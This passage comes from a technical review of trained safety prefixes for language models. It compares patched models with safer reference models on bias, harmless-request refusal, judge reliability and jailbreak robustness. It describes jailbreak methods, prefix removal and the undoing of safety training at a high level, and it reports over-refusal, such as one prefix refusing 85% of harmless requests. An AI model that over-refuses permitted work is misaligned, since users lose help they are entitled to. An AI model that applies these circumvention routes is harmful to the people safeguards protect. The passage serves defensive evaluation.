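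The gap was larger for students from another family. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B ended at 11.57% and 11.86%, still better than the 18.74% and 16.66% from ordinary safety training. These models split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the method first had to group tokens that cover the same text. Pairing tokens by position instead left the 3B student at 23.58%.

### Gender bias: the words and the probabilities

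The gender-bias experiment is the clearest test of whether a patch changes only the words a model writes or also the probabilities it assigns to possible words. Arif and colleagues used openings such as "My friend likes collecting, and", which a model can continue with or without revealing the friend's gender. They made each reference model by fine-tuning the base model with Debias Tuning, an existing method whose loss rewards gender-neutral wording and directly evens out the probabilities of female and male words.

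Besides counting the sentences that contain gendered words, they measured a quantity that can be called the pronoun gap:

|F − M| / (F + M),

where F and M are the total probabilities that the model gives to female and male words as the next token. The gap is averaged over all openings. If F is 0.03 and M is 0.01, the gap is 0.5. It is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when the model considers only one gender.

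| Base model | Gendered sentences: alone | Patched | Reference | Pronoun gap: alone | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

(Vicuna is a chat model built on Llama.)

All three patched models match their references almost exactly in the words they write, but their pronoun gaps differ much more. The patch closed the whole distance to the reference's gap on Vicuna-7B, about two thirds on Llama-2-7B and only 6% on Vicuna-13B. On average, the favoured gender gets about 72% of the probability that goes to gendered words when the gap is 0.43, and 57% at the reference's gap of 0.14.

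The training data make this failure likely. An answer that avoids pronouns does not show how the reference would divide the remaining probability between "he" and "she". A prefix can reproduce such answers perfectly by making both words unlikely, without changing the ratio between them.

The filter for preference pairs uses the pronoun gap, but this may not help much. On Vicuna-13B, the base model's gap exceeds the reference model's by 0.31, which adds about 0.155 to the difference in bias scores, more than the 0.1 the filter requires. If Arif and colleagues computed the gap from the opening alone, as their formula implies, a typical pair would pass even when neither answer contained a gendered word, and such a pair gives the prefix no example of what to change.

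How much the hidden difference matters depends on how likely gendered words are. If their combined probability is 0.001, moving the gap from 0.43 to 0.14 shifts less than 0.0002 of the total probability, so the patched model could still be very close to the reference in total variation distance. The bias would reappear where the text almost forces a choice of pronoun, for example in a story about one engineer. The test used greedy decoding, which also hides any word that is always the second most likely. Greedy decoding probably doesn't fully explain why gendered words were rare, because a bias patch for Llama-2-7B still produced them in only 1% of sentences in a test with 25 continuations per opening.

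The patched Vicuna-7B matches its reference on both bias measures, but the published examples suggest that it isn't a close copy. It gave the same continuation for a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting: "is very social and outgoing. They are always eager to learn new things". It then said that the friend likes to travel. The reference described one friend as kind and the other as well organised. Two examples prove little, but a model that answered every opening with the same gender-neutral paragraph would score well on both measures.

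Arif and colleagues saw something similar when they ran a bias patch on openings from the toxicity test. The toxic rate was 0%, lower than with any toxicity patch for the same model. But the repetition measure rose from 0.044 to 0.575, so they rightly didn't count this as a safety gain.

### Harmless requests

Alfarra and colleagues tested their patched models more thoroughly on harmless inputs. They gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 BeaverTails requests labelled safe, and counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. They also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, and the GSM8K mathematics problems.

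| System | Harmless requests refused | IFEval, instructions followed | GSM8K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.25% | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Guarded system | 35.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| TV-DiSP prefix | 36.1% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| KL-DiSP prefix | 84.6% | 67.7% | 45.1% |

The base model already refuses more than a quarter of these requests, probably because many BeaverTails questions touch on sensitive subjects even when they are harmless. The guard raises the refusal rate by almost nine percentage points. A faithful copy should reproduce these extra refusals, even though they are unwanted, and the TV-DiSP prefix comes within four requests of the reference's total. This is the closest match to a reference on harmless requests in either study.

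However, the two systems may refuse different requests even though their totals are equal. If each refused 36% of requests independently of the other, they would agree on only 54%. Alfarra and colleagues have both systems' answers to all 2,000 requests, so they could report how often the decisions agree. The test also favours the prefix, because its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test requests.

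The KL-DiSP prefix, whose loss has no cap on refusals, is far from the guarded system on this measure, but it scores higher than TV-DiSP on IFEval. A model that refused 85% of IFEval prompts could hardly follow 67.7% of the instructions, so the KL-DiSP prefix must refuse mainly when a request resembles its training prompts. A general usefulness benchmark can therefore miss severe over-refusal.

The mathematics scores show a different error. A safety guard should almost never block the solution to a school mathematics problem, so the guarded system should score about the same as the base model, and a good copy of it should lose almost nothing. The TV-DiSP prefix loses 4.0 points and the KL-DiSP prefix loses 7.4. Alfarra and colleagues call the loss of usefulness minimal, which is reasonable for a model that gains so much safety. The REINFORCE prefix, which barely improved safety, scored 54.9%,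 so the loss doesn't seem to come simply from having a hundred trained vectors in front of the input.

The KL-DiSP prefix cut the 1-billion-parameter model's usefulness by 20%, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Alfarra and colleagues warn that compressing the weights to 4 bits makes MMLU scores noisy, and they use the scores only for rough comparisons between methods.

For the toxicity patches, MMLU also allows a comparison with the reference. On the two Llama models, the patched model and its reference were within one percentage point of each other. On Aya-23, the patched model scored 44.0% and the reference 48.2%. Arif and colleagues also list three subjects separately:

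| Subject | Aya-23 alone | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 66.0% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| World religions | 76.6% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| High school mathematics | 28.9% | 26.7% | 28.9% |

The reference became less toxic without losing any of this knowledge, so the loss comes from the patch. The loss may be worst on subjects close to the text that the patch suppresses, such as hacking and religion. Three subjects are too few to tell, and the mathematics score could not fall far because guessing gives 25%. Arif and colleagues attribute the loss to the very strong suppression of toxicity in this model and recommend a milder setting.

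### The missing test of the refusal patch

Arif and colleagues did not report any test of the refusal patch on harmless requests. Their MMLU results are for the toxicity patches. All three patched models and their references had an attack success rate of 0%, but a model that refused every message would also score 0%.

The references might refuse too much, because Arif and colleagues fine-tuned them on refusals. In that case even a perfect copy could be useless as an assistant. They did not test for this, though it would have taken little extra work. The requests in their jailbreak experiments came from JailbreakBench, which also contains harmless requests on similar subjects. Sharma and colleagues used those harmless requests to test Sysformer.

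Another of their results suggests that a prefix can learn to refuse without refusing everything. With the stacked patches for three policies, Llama-2-7B answered every harmful request safely, but it still continued the toxicity openings instead of refusing, as its 93% toxic rate shows. This evidence is limited because the training mixed in examples of the earlier policies, and because the openings are unfinished sentences, which are very different from harmless requests to a chatbot.

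The suspiciously identical perplexities of the patched models and references also don't show whether the prefix copies more than refusals. Even if the figures were right, they would show only that the two models' answers were equally predictable to Llama-2-7B, which scored them. Different texts can have the same perplexity, and two models that always gave the same fixed refusal would match exactly.

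Arif and colleagues say that perplexity stays similar after patching, but it is similar only to the reference model's. It rose from between 2.2 and 2.3 for the unpatched models to about 9 with the patch. The rise isn't necessarily a fault, because a short refusal and a long list of instructions are different kinds of text. For the same reason, it doesn't measure the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

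### How much depends on the judge

A comparison between a patched model and its reference also depends on which judge rates the answers. Alfarra and colleagues had two guard models judge how the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, without a prefix, answered the same 400 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B rated 71% of the answers safe, and Granite Guardian 8B rated 92.25% safe. If both judged the same answers, they disagreed on at least 85 of them.

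Granite Guardian's figure rose to 98.25% with the TV-DiSP prefix. This gain of six percentage points is less than a third of the 21-point gap between the judges' figures for the unpatched model. The prefix seems to work, but the unpatched model may have had far fewer failures to remove than Llama Guard's ratings imply.

No human rated these answers, so it is unclear which judge is right. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, offer some evidence that Llama Guard 3 overcounts successful attacks. They had eight evaluators judge 1,040 answers that two Llama chat models gave under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer and found 48 successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of these but also flagged 20 other answers, so nearly a third of the answers it flagged were not successful attacks by the researcher's labels. However, those labels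 came from only one person, and the prompt for Llama Guard left out the list of hazard categories in its official template.

The classifiers disagree partly because they use different criteria for harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer carries out the requested behaviour, treated it as parody.

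Automated judges do worst on answers that look harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to HarmBench requests. One automated judge had marked all of these answers as harmful, but people found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges would do better on a normal mixture of answers, because it would include obvious refusals, which this selection left out.

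The paper also cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A safety prefix that teaches a model to apologise first may therefore lead some judges to rate an answer as safe even when harmful instructions follow the apology.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword search with a language-model judge on 79 models. The two methods gave different attack success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A prefix that cuts failures from 70% to near zero would show an improvement under almost any judge.

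The ranking is less reliable when two systems have similar attack success rates, as a patched model and a good reference should. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the two models' rates were 4.2% and 5.0% according to human labels, 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. Someone using only one of these automated tools could have concluded that one model was clearly safer, but which model would have depended on the tool.

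### When a safe teacher makes the student less safe

Copying a safe model's answers can even backfire. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They used these answers to train LoRA adapters for three smaller models, then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The students' rates were:

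| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students moved away from the teacher when they were trained on all of its outputs. In repeated runs, the increase was statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter gave a similar result, 19.8%.

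Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary answers, which are safe but discuss sensitive material at some length, for example by explaining a controversial event or steering a role-play away from harm. A language model classified 33.1% of the training answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. When the boundary answers were removed, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half.

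The boundary answers may have taught the students to engage with dangerous subjects, but not where the teacher would judge it right to stop. The smaller dataset could explain some of the difference, because less training also does less damage. All three models lost four to nine percentage points on GSM8K, with or without the boundary answers.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with a prefix. A frozen model can't permanently lose its original safety training, but a prefix could still learn to override it. The references in Arif and colleagues' refusal experiment had learned mostly plain refusals, so their answers probably contained few boundary cases. A more capable reference would write many of them, and a filter that removes unsafe answers would keep them because they are safe. The most useful part of the reference's behaviour would then be the hardest to copy.

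### Measuring the match directly

A proper test would compare the next-token probabilities of the two models on the same text. At each position k, it would calculate

D(k) = average of KL( R(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ‖ B(· | P, x, y₍<ₖ₎) )

over many prompts x and answers y. R is the reference and B with the prefix P is the patched model.

Researchers already make very similar measurements. *SAVeR²* averages KL divergence at each token position, separately for safety prompts and general ones, but compares a trained model with its own base model. Fu and colleagues compared a teacher and student on 500 fixed answers to harmful requests, half of them plain and half adversarial, and made sure both models read the same text before each prediction.

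Testing whether a safety prefix copies the reference or only its refusals requires three groups of prompts. Harmful prompts show whether the prefix has learned to refuse, and harmless ones show how else it has changed the model's behaviour. Borderline prompts are the most informative, because a good reference answers some and refuses others. Each group's results need to be reported separately, because an average over all three could hide a failure in one.

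Each result also needs a comparison with the unpatched model. Suppose the patch reduces the divergence from the reference on harmful prompts from 2.0 to 0.2 nats per token, but raises it on harmless prompts from 0.02 to 0.10. The divergence has then fallen by 90% on harmful prompts and grown fivefold on harmless ones. The divergence on harmless prompts, though still small per token, adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token answer.

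The divergence between the two models should be measured on answers from each model in turn. Suppose the reference complies with a request one time in a million and the patched model complies 1% of the time. The divergence is then only about 0.01 nats over the reference's answers but about 0.08 nats over the patched model's, and the second figure grows as the reference's chance of complying shrinks. Measuring over the patched model's answers is therefore better at detecting rare harmful answers.

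Computing the exact next-token probabilities of a guarded reference system takes a lot of computation, but there are shortcuts for the easy cases. On harmless prompts where the guard blocks almost nothing, the base model's probabilities can serve as the target. On prompts where the guard blocks almost everything, it is enough to check how likely the patched model is to give the fixed refusal. Borderline prompts still require estimates of how the guard would score unfinished answers.

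The reference may not be the right target for harmless prompts. A company that patches a model may want the reference's refusals but the unpatched model's answers to everything else. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) takes this approach to repair a model that has lost its safety training. The original safe model is the teacher on harmful prompts, and the damaged model is its own teacher on ordinary tasks. If that is the goal, the test should measure how far the patched model is from the unpatched one on harmless prompts.

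When the reference returns only text, without token probabilities, one can still draw, say, twenty answers per prompt from each model and compare how often they refuse. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate on any one prompt, so even two identical models would appear to differ. Comparing two separate batches from the reference would show how much difference to expect from chance.

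## Whether the behaviour holds under attack or when the prefix is removed

A patched model that matches its reference on ordinary requests may still fail when someone tries to get around the prefix, deletes it or changes the base model. Both safety studies tested jailbreaks, but neither tested a trained prefix after a change to the base model.

### The jailbreak tests

Arif and colleagues attacked the models from their refusal experiment with three kinds of jailbreak: automated rewording of the request, extra tokens added to it, and ready-made jailbreak texts. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Every attack succeeded on every request against the base models, even with the written safety sentence in place, while none succeeded against the patched models or the references. The results were the same for Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

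The patches were trained only on plain harmful requests, so they can't have memorised the jailbreaks. But the refusal patch has no published test on harmless requests, so it might refuse everything. Testing it on harmless requests with and without the jailbreak texts would show whether it refuses because of the harm, because of the jailbreak text, or regardless of the request.

The attacks were also fairly weak. The automated attacker had only five tries per request, and Arif and colleagues describe the added-token attack as a simplified version. These attacks worked on the base models, which already complied with about 70% of plain harmful requests. The references were much harder targets because they had been fine-tuned to refuse, and an attack that never succeeds against the reference can't show whether the patched model is any weaker. For each attack, 0 successes out of 100 is also compatible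 with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Arif and colleagues call the attacks adaptive, and the automated attacker does revise its request after seeing the model's answer, but it doesn't use the prefix's vectors. They don't say whether they tuned the added tokens against the patched model or reused tokens that had worked on the base model. They list stronger adaptive attacks as an open question in their conclusion.

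Alfarra and colleagues got weaker but perhaps more informative results when they tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 against a well-known role-play jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 8B rated 37% of the answers safe without the prefix and 77% with it. The prefix therefore cut unsafe answers by almost two thirds, but nearly a quarter of all answers were still unsafe. They don't report how many requests they used.

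They also tested the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 requests from the Detect-Jailbreak collection. The safety score rose by just over five percentage points on each model, or about 25 answers. They chose requests with ordinary wording and left out machine-optimised attacks, so this test doesn't cover the attacks most likely to exploit a particular prefix.

### What is lost with the guard

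Alfarra and colleagues argue that replacing the guard with a prefix gives attackers fewer components to target and hides the unfiltered answer, which an attacker might otherwise exploit. Both points are true, but removing the guard also removes a second line of defence. An attacker no longer has to get harmful text past the guard after making the base model write it.

In the role-play attack, the base model gave unsafe answers 63% of the time and the patched model 23%. If the guard missed one in ten of the base model's unsafe answers, the guarded system would give unsafe answers about 6% of the time. The guard would have to miss more than a third of the unsafe answers to do as badly as the prefix. This is possible because the guard also reads the jailbreak text and can be misled by it, but Alfarra and colleagues don't report the guarded system's score on this attack.

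### Attackers who know the prefix

An attacker with the weights and the prefix can search for a request that defeats that exact combination. Alfarra and colleagues expect that a strong enough attacker with this access could break their patched model, especially by targeting the trained vectors directly. They suggest including attacks in the training, adapting the prefix to each request, or adding light monitoring. Arif and colleagues say that patches should complement safety training of the full model, not replace it.

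Neither study measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the prefix. The closest evidence comes from *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a defensive prefix of 15 ordinary text tokens. The method alternates between improving an attack and improving the prefix. It also trains on harmless questions so that the model keeps answering them. The table gives success rates for an attack that optimises tokens added to the request.

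| Model | No prefix | Prefix hidden from the attacker | Prefix known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 0% | 12% |

Knowing the prefix helped the attacker a lot, but the prefix still stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. A near-zero score against an attacker who can't see the defence is therefore a poor guide to its performance against one who can. Trained vectors might do better than text because they can carry more information, or worse because neither safety study trained its prefixes against attacks.

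The same experiment shows that a prefix can help a model resist jailbreaks without making it refuse everything. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Vicuna-7B's score rose from 6.55 to 6.68 with the prefix, and Llama-2-7B's rose from 6.75 to 6.78.

Mo and colleagues argue that withstanding an attacker with full access is too demanding a goal, and that defenders should concentrate on attackers who can't see the defence. This is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It is harder to justify for a patch that a vendor sends to every customer, because an attacker with one leaked copy could develop a jailbreak in private and then use it against everyone with the same model and patch.

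### Leaving the prefix out

Anyone who runs the model can delete the prefix instead of using a jailbreak. The weights are unchanged, so the model then behaves exactly as it did before the prefix was added. The models in Arif and colleagues' refusal experiment would go back to complying with most harmful requests.

This matters for people who control the device or the software. In the Qualcomm setting, the model runs on the user's own phone, so the person the prefix is meant to restrain may also be able to remove it. Most phone owners wouldn't know how to alter an app in this way, but a determined one might. (For the models in that study the point is partly academic, since anyone can already download the unpatched weights.)

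People who can only send requests can't remove the prefix, because the provider's software adds its vectors before the model processes the text. They would have to find a jailbreak instead. Arif and colleagues mainly have in mind a business that asks its vendor to fix a safety problem. The business could remove the prefix but has little reason to, and its customers have no way to do so.

The severity of this weakness also depends on what the prefix is compared with. Someone who controls a phone can also switch off a separate guard, so the prefix is no easier to remove than the system it copies. Safety training in a reference model's weights is moderately harder to remove. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training with 100 harmful examples, but that still takes some data, computing power and skill, whereas deleting a prefix takes almost none.

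#### Rollback

Arif and colleagues count easy removal as a benefit, because a vendor can withdraw a faulty patch without changing the model. The toxicity patch for Aya-23 lowers accuracy on MMLU, for example, and a customer who found that unacceptable could delete the patch and immediately recover the old accuracy. Undoing a full model update would require keeping a copy of the old weights or downloading them again.

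A LoRA adapter offers the same advantage unless someone has merged it into the weights. Rolling back either patch also brings back the safety problem it was meant to fix, so the vendor still needs a better patch.

### When the base model changes

A prefix is trained for one set of weights. Arif and colleagues swapped the reference model in some experiments, but always ran the prefix on the base model they had trained it for. Evidence from other tasks suggests that moving a prefix to a changed model is risky.

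In *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) tried to reuse prefixes across T5 models. They learned a conversion from one model's word embeddings to the other's, then applied it to the prefix. The table gives accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, averaged over target models of the smaller size.

| Dataset | No prefix | Converted prefix | New prefix trained for the model |
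|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 59.2% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| IMDB | 65.6% | 67.1% | 94.2% |

In the best settings, 88.9% of converted prefixes beat the model without a prefix, but usually not by much. These scores came from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. When the model had to write its answer freely, the converted prefixes scored zero because the text matched none of the permitted answers. This is a bad sign for safety prefixes, which have to control free text.

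The experiment was a harsher test than a typical update, though, because the models had been trained separately, whereas a fine-tuned model stays much closer to the model it was tuned from. Prefixes also transferred less reliably the longer they had trained on the original model. On SST2, prefixes initialised from random values transferred less reliably than those initialised from the embeddings of the answer words. Starting from a written instruction, as Arif and colleagues do, may therefore help transfer a little, but their 40 epochs of toxicity training may not.

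More recent work on other tasks is mixed. For models that find objects in images, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that prefixes kept some of their effect on a different model version and outperformed written descriptions of them on 18 of 20 datasets, but most of their value was tied to the original model. *IterCOMP* (2026) assumes, without testing this, that any model update requires retraining the prefix.

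#### Ordinary updates and further fine-tuning

An experiment with LoRA adapters comes closer to a normal update. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Qwen2 and used them unchanged on Qwen2.5, which has the same architecture but more training.

| Test | Old adapter, old model | Old adapter, new model | New adapter, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
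| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1% | 18.1% | 72.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8% | 75.6% | 75.0% |

The old adapter ruined the new model's performance on two of these tests but worked well on the third. If safety prefixes behave the same way, good scores on other tasks after an update would be no evidence that the safety behaviour had survived.

Gu and colleagues found that attention activity stayed similar between versions of the model, while activity in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, changed much more. They then switched off random parts of the feed-forward layers during training so that the adapter would depend on them less. An adapter trained this way scored 84.6% on GSM8K after being moved to another version. The same method, which neither safety study tried, might make a prefix more durable. A prefix might already have an advantage because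 it influences the text through attention.

A vendor can avoid the problem by training a new patch after each update, since training one takes little compute. This is harder when a customer fine-tunes the model privately, because the vendor may not have the resulting weights. Arif and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that a patch can work on a model that fine-tuning has made more compliant, but they trained that patch after the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an existing patch would still work.

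#### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Compress, Then Prompt* (2023) reports that prefixes trained on a compressed LLaMA-7B transferred to other compression levels "to a certain degree", but it measured accuracy, not safety.

Alfarra and colleagues used 4-bit weights throughout, as did Arif and colleagues in their refusal experiment. These results show that a prefix can work on a quantised model, but not that a prefix trained at one precision works at another. Alfarra and colleagues also tested a model on a phone, with the prefix itself stored at 4 bits. They measured instruction-following and mathematics, but gave only two examples of successful refusals, which are too few to tell whether the safety gain fully survived.

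#### A new chat template

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around each message. Changing it can weaken a model's safety even when the weights stay the same. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* tests five ways to repair the weights of a Llama-2 chat model after harmful fine-tuning. The repaired models' attack success rates ranged from 2.4% to 30.9% with the template used for the repair, and from 19.7% to 42.3% with a minimal template.

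Much of that increase came from the model rather than the repairs. The original model's rate, before any harmful fine-tuning, rose from 1.7% to 18.6% with the same change of template, so the best repair was only about one point worse than the original in both cases. A third template lowered the rate for every repaired model. A prefix could be more sensitive to the template than these repairs were, because the template's text sits between the trained vectors and the user's request, or less sensitive if it has learned to react mainly to the request. Neither safety study changed the template after training.

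#### Long conversations

A patch that makes the model reliably refuse a harmful first message might not do so when the same message comes at the end of a long conversation, and neither study reports a test of this. Arif and colleagues trained the refusal patch on sequences of at most 256 tokens, and its share of the attention may shrink as the text gets longer. If every position got an equal attention score, fifty vectors would get 20% of the attention when followed by 200 tokens of text, but only 0.5% when followed by 10,000. Trained vectors can get much higher scores than ordinary text, so the real decline may be far smaller.
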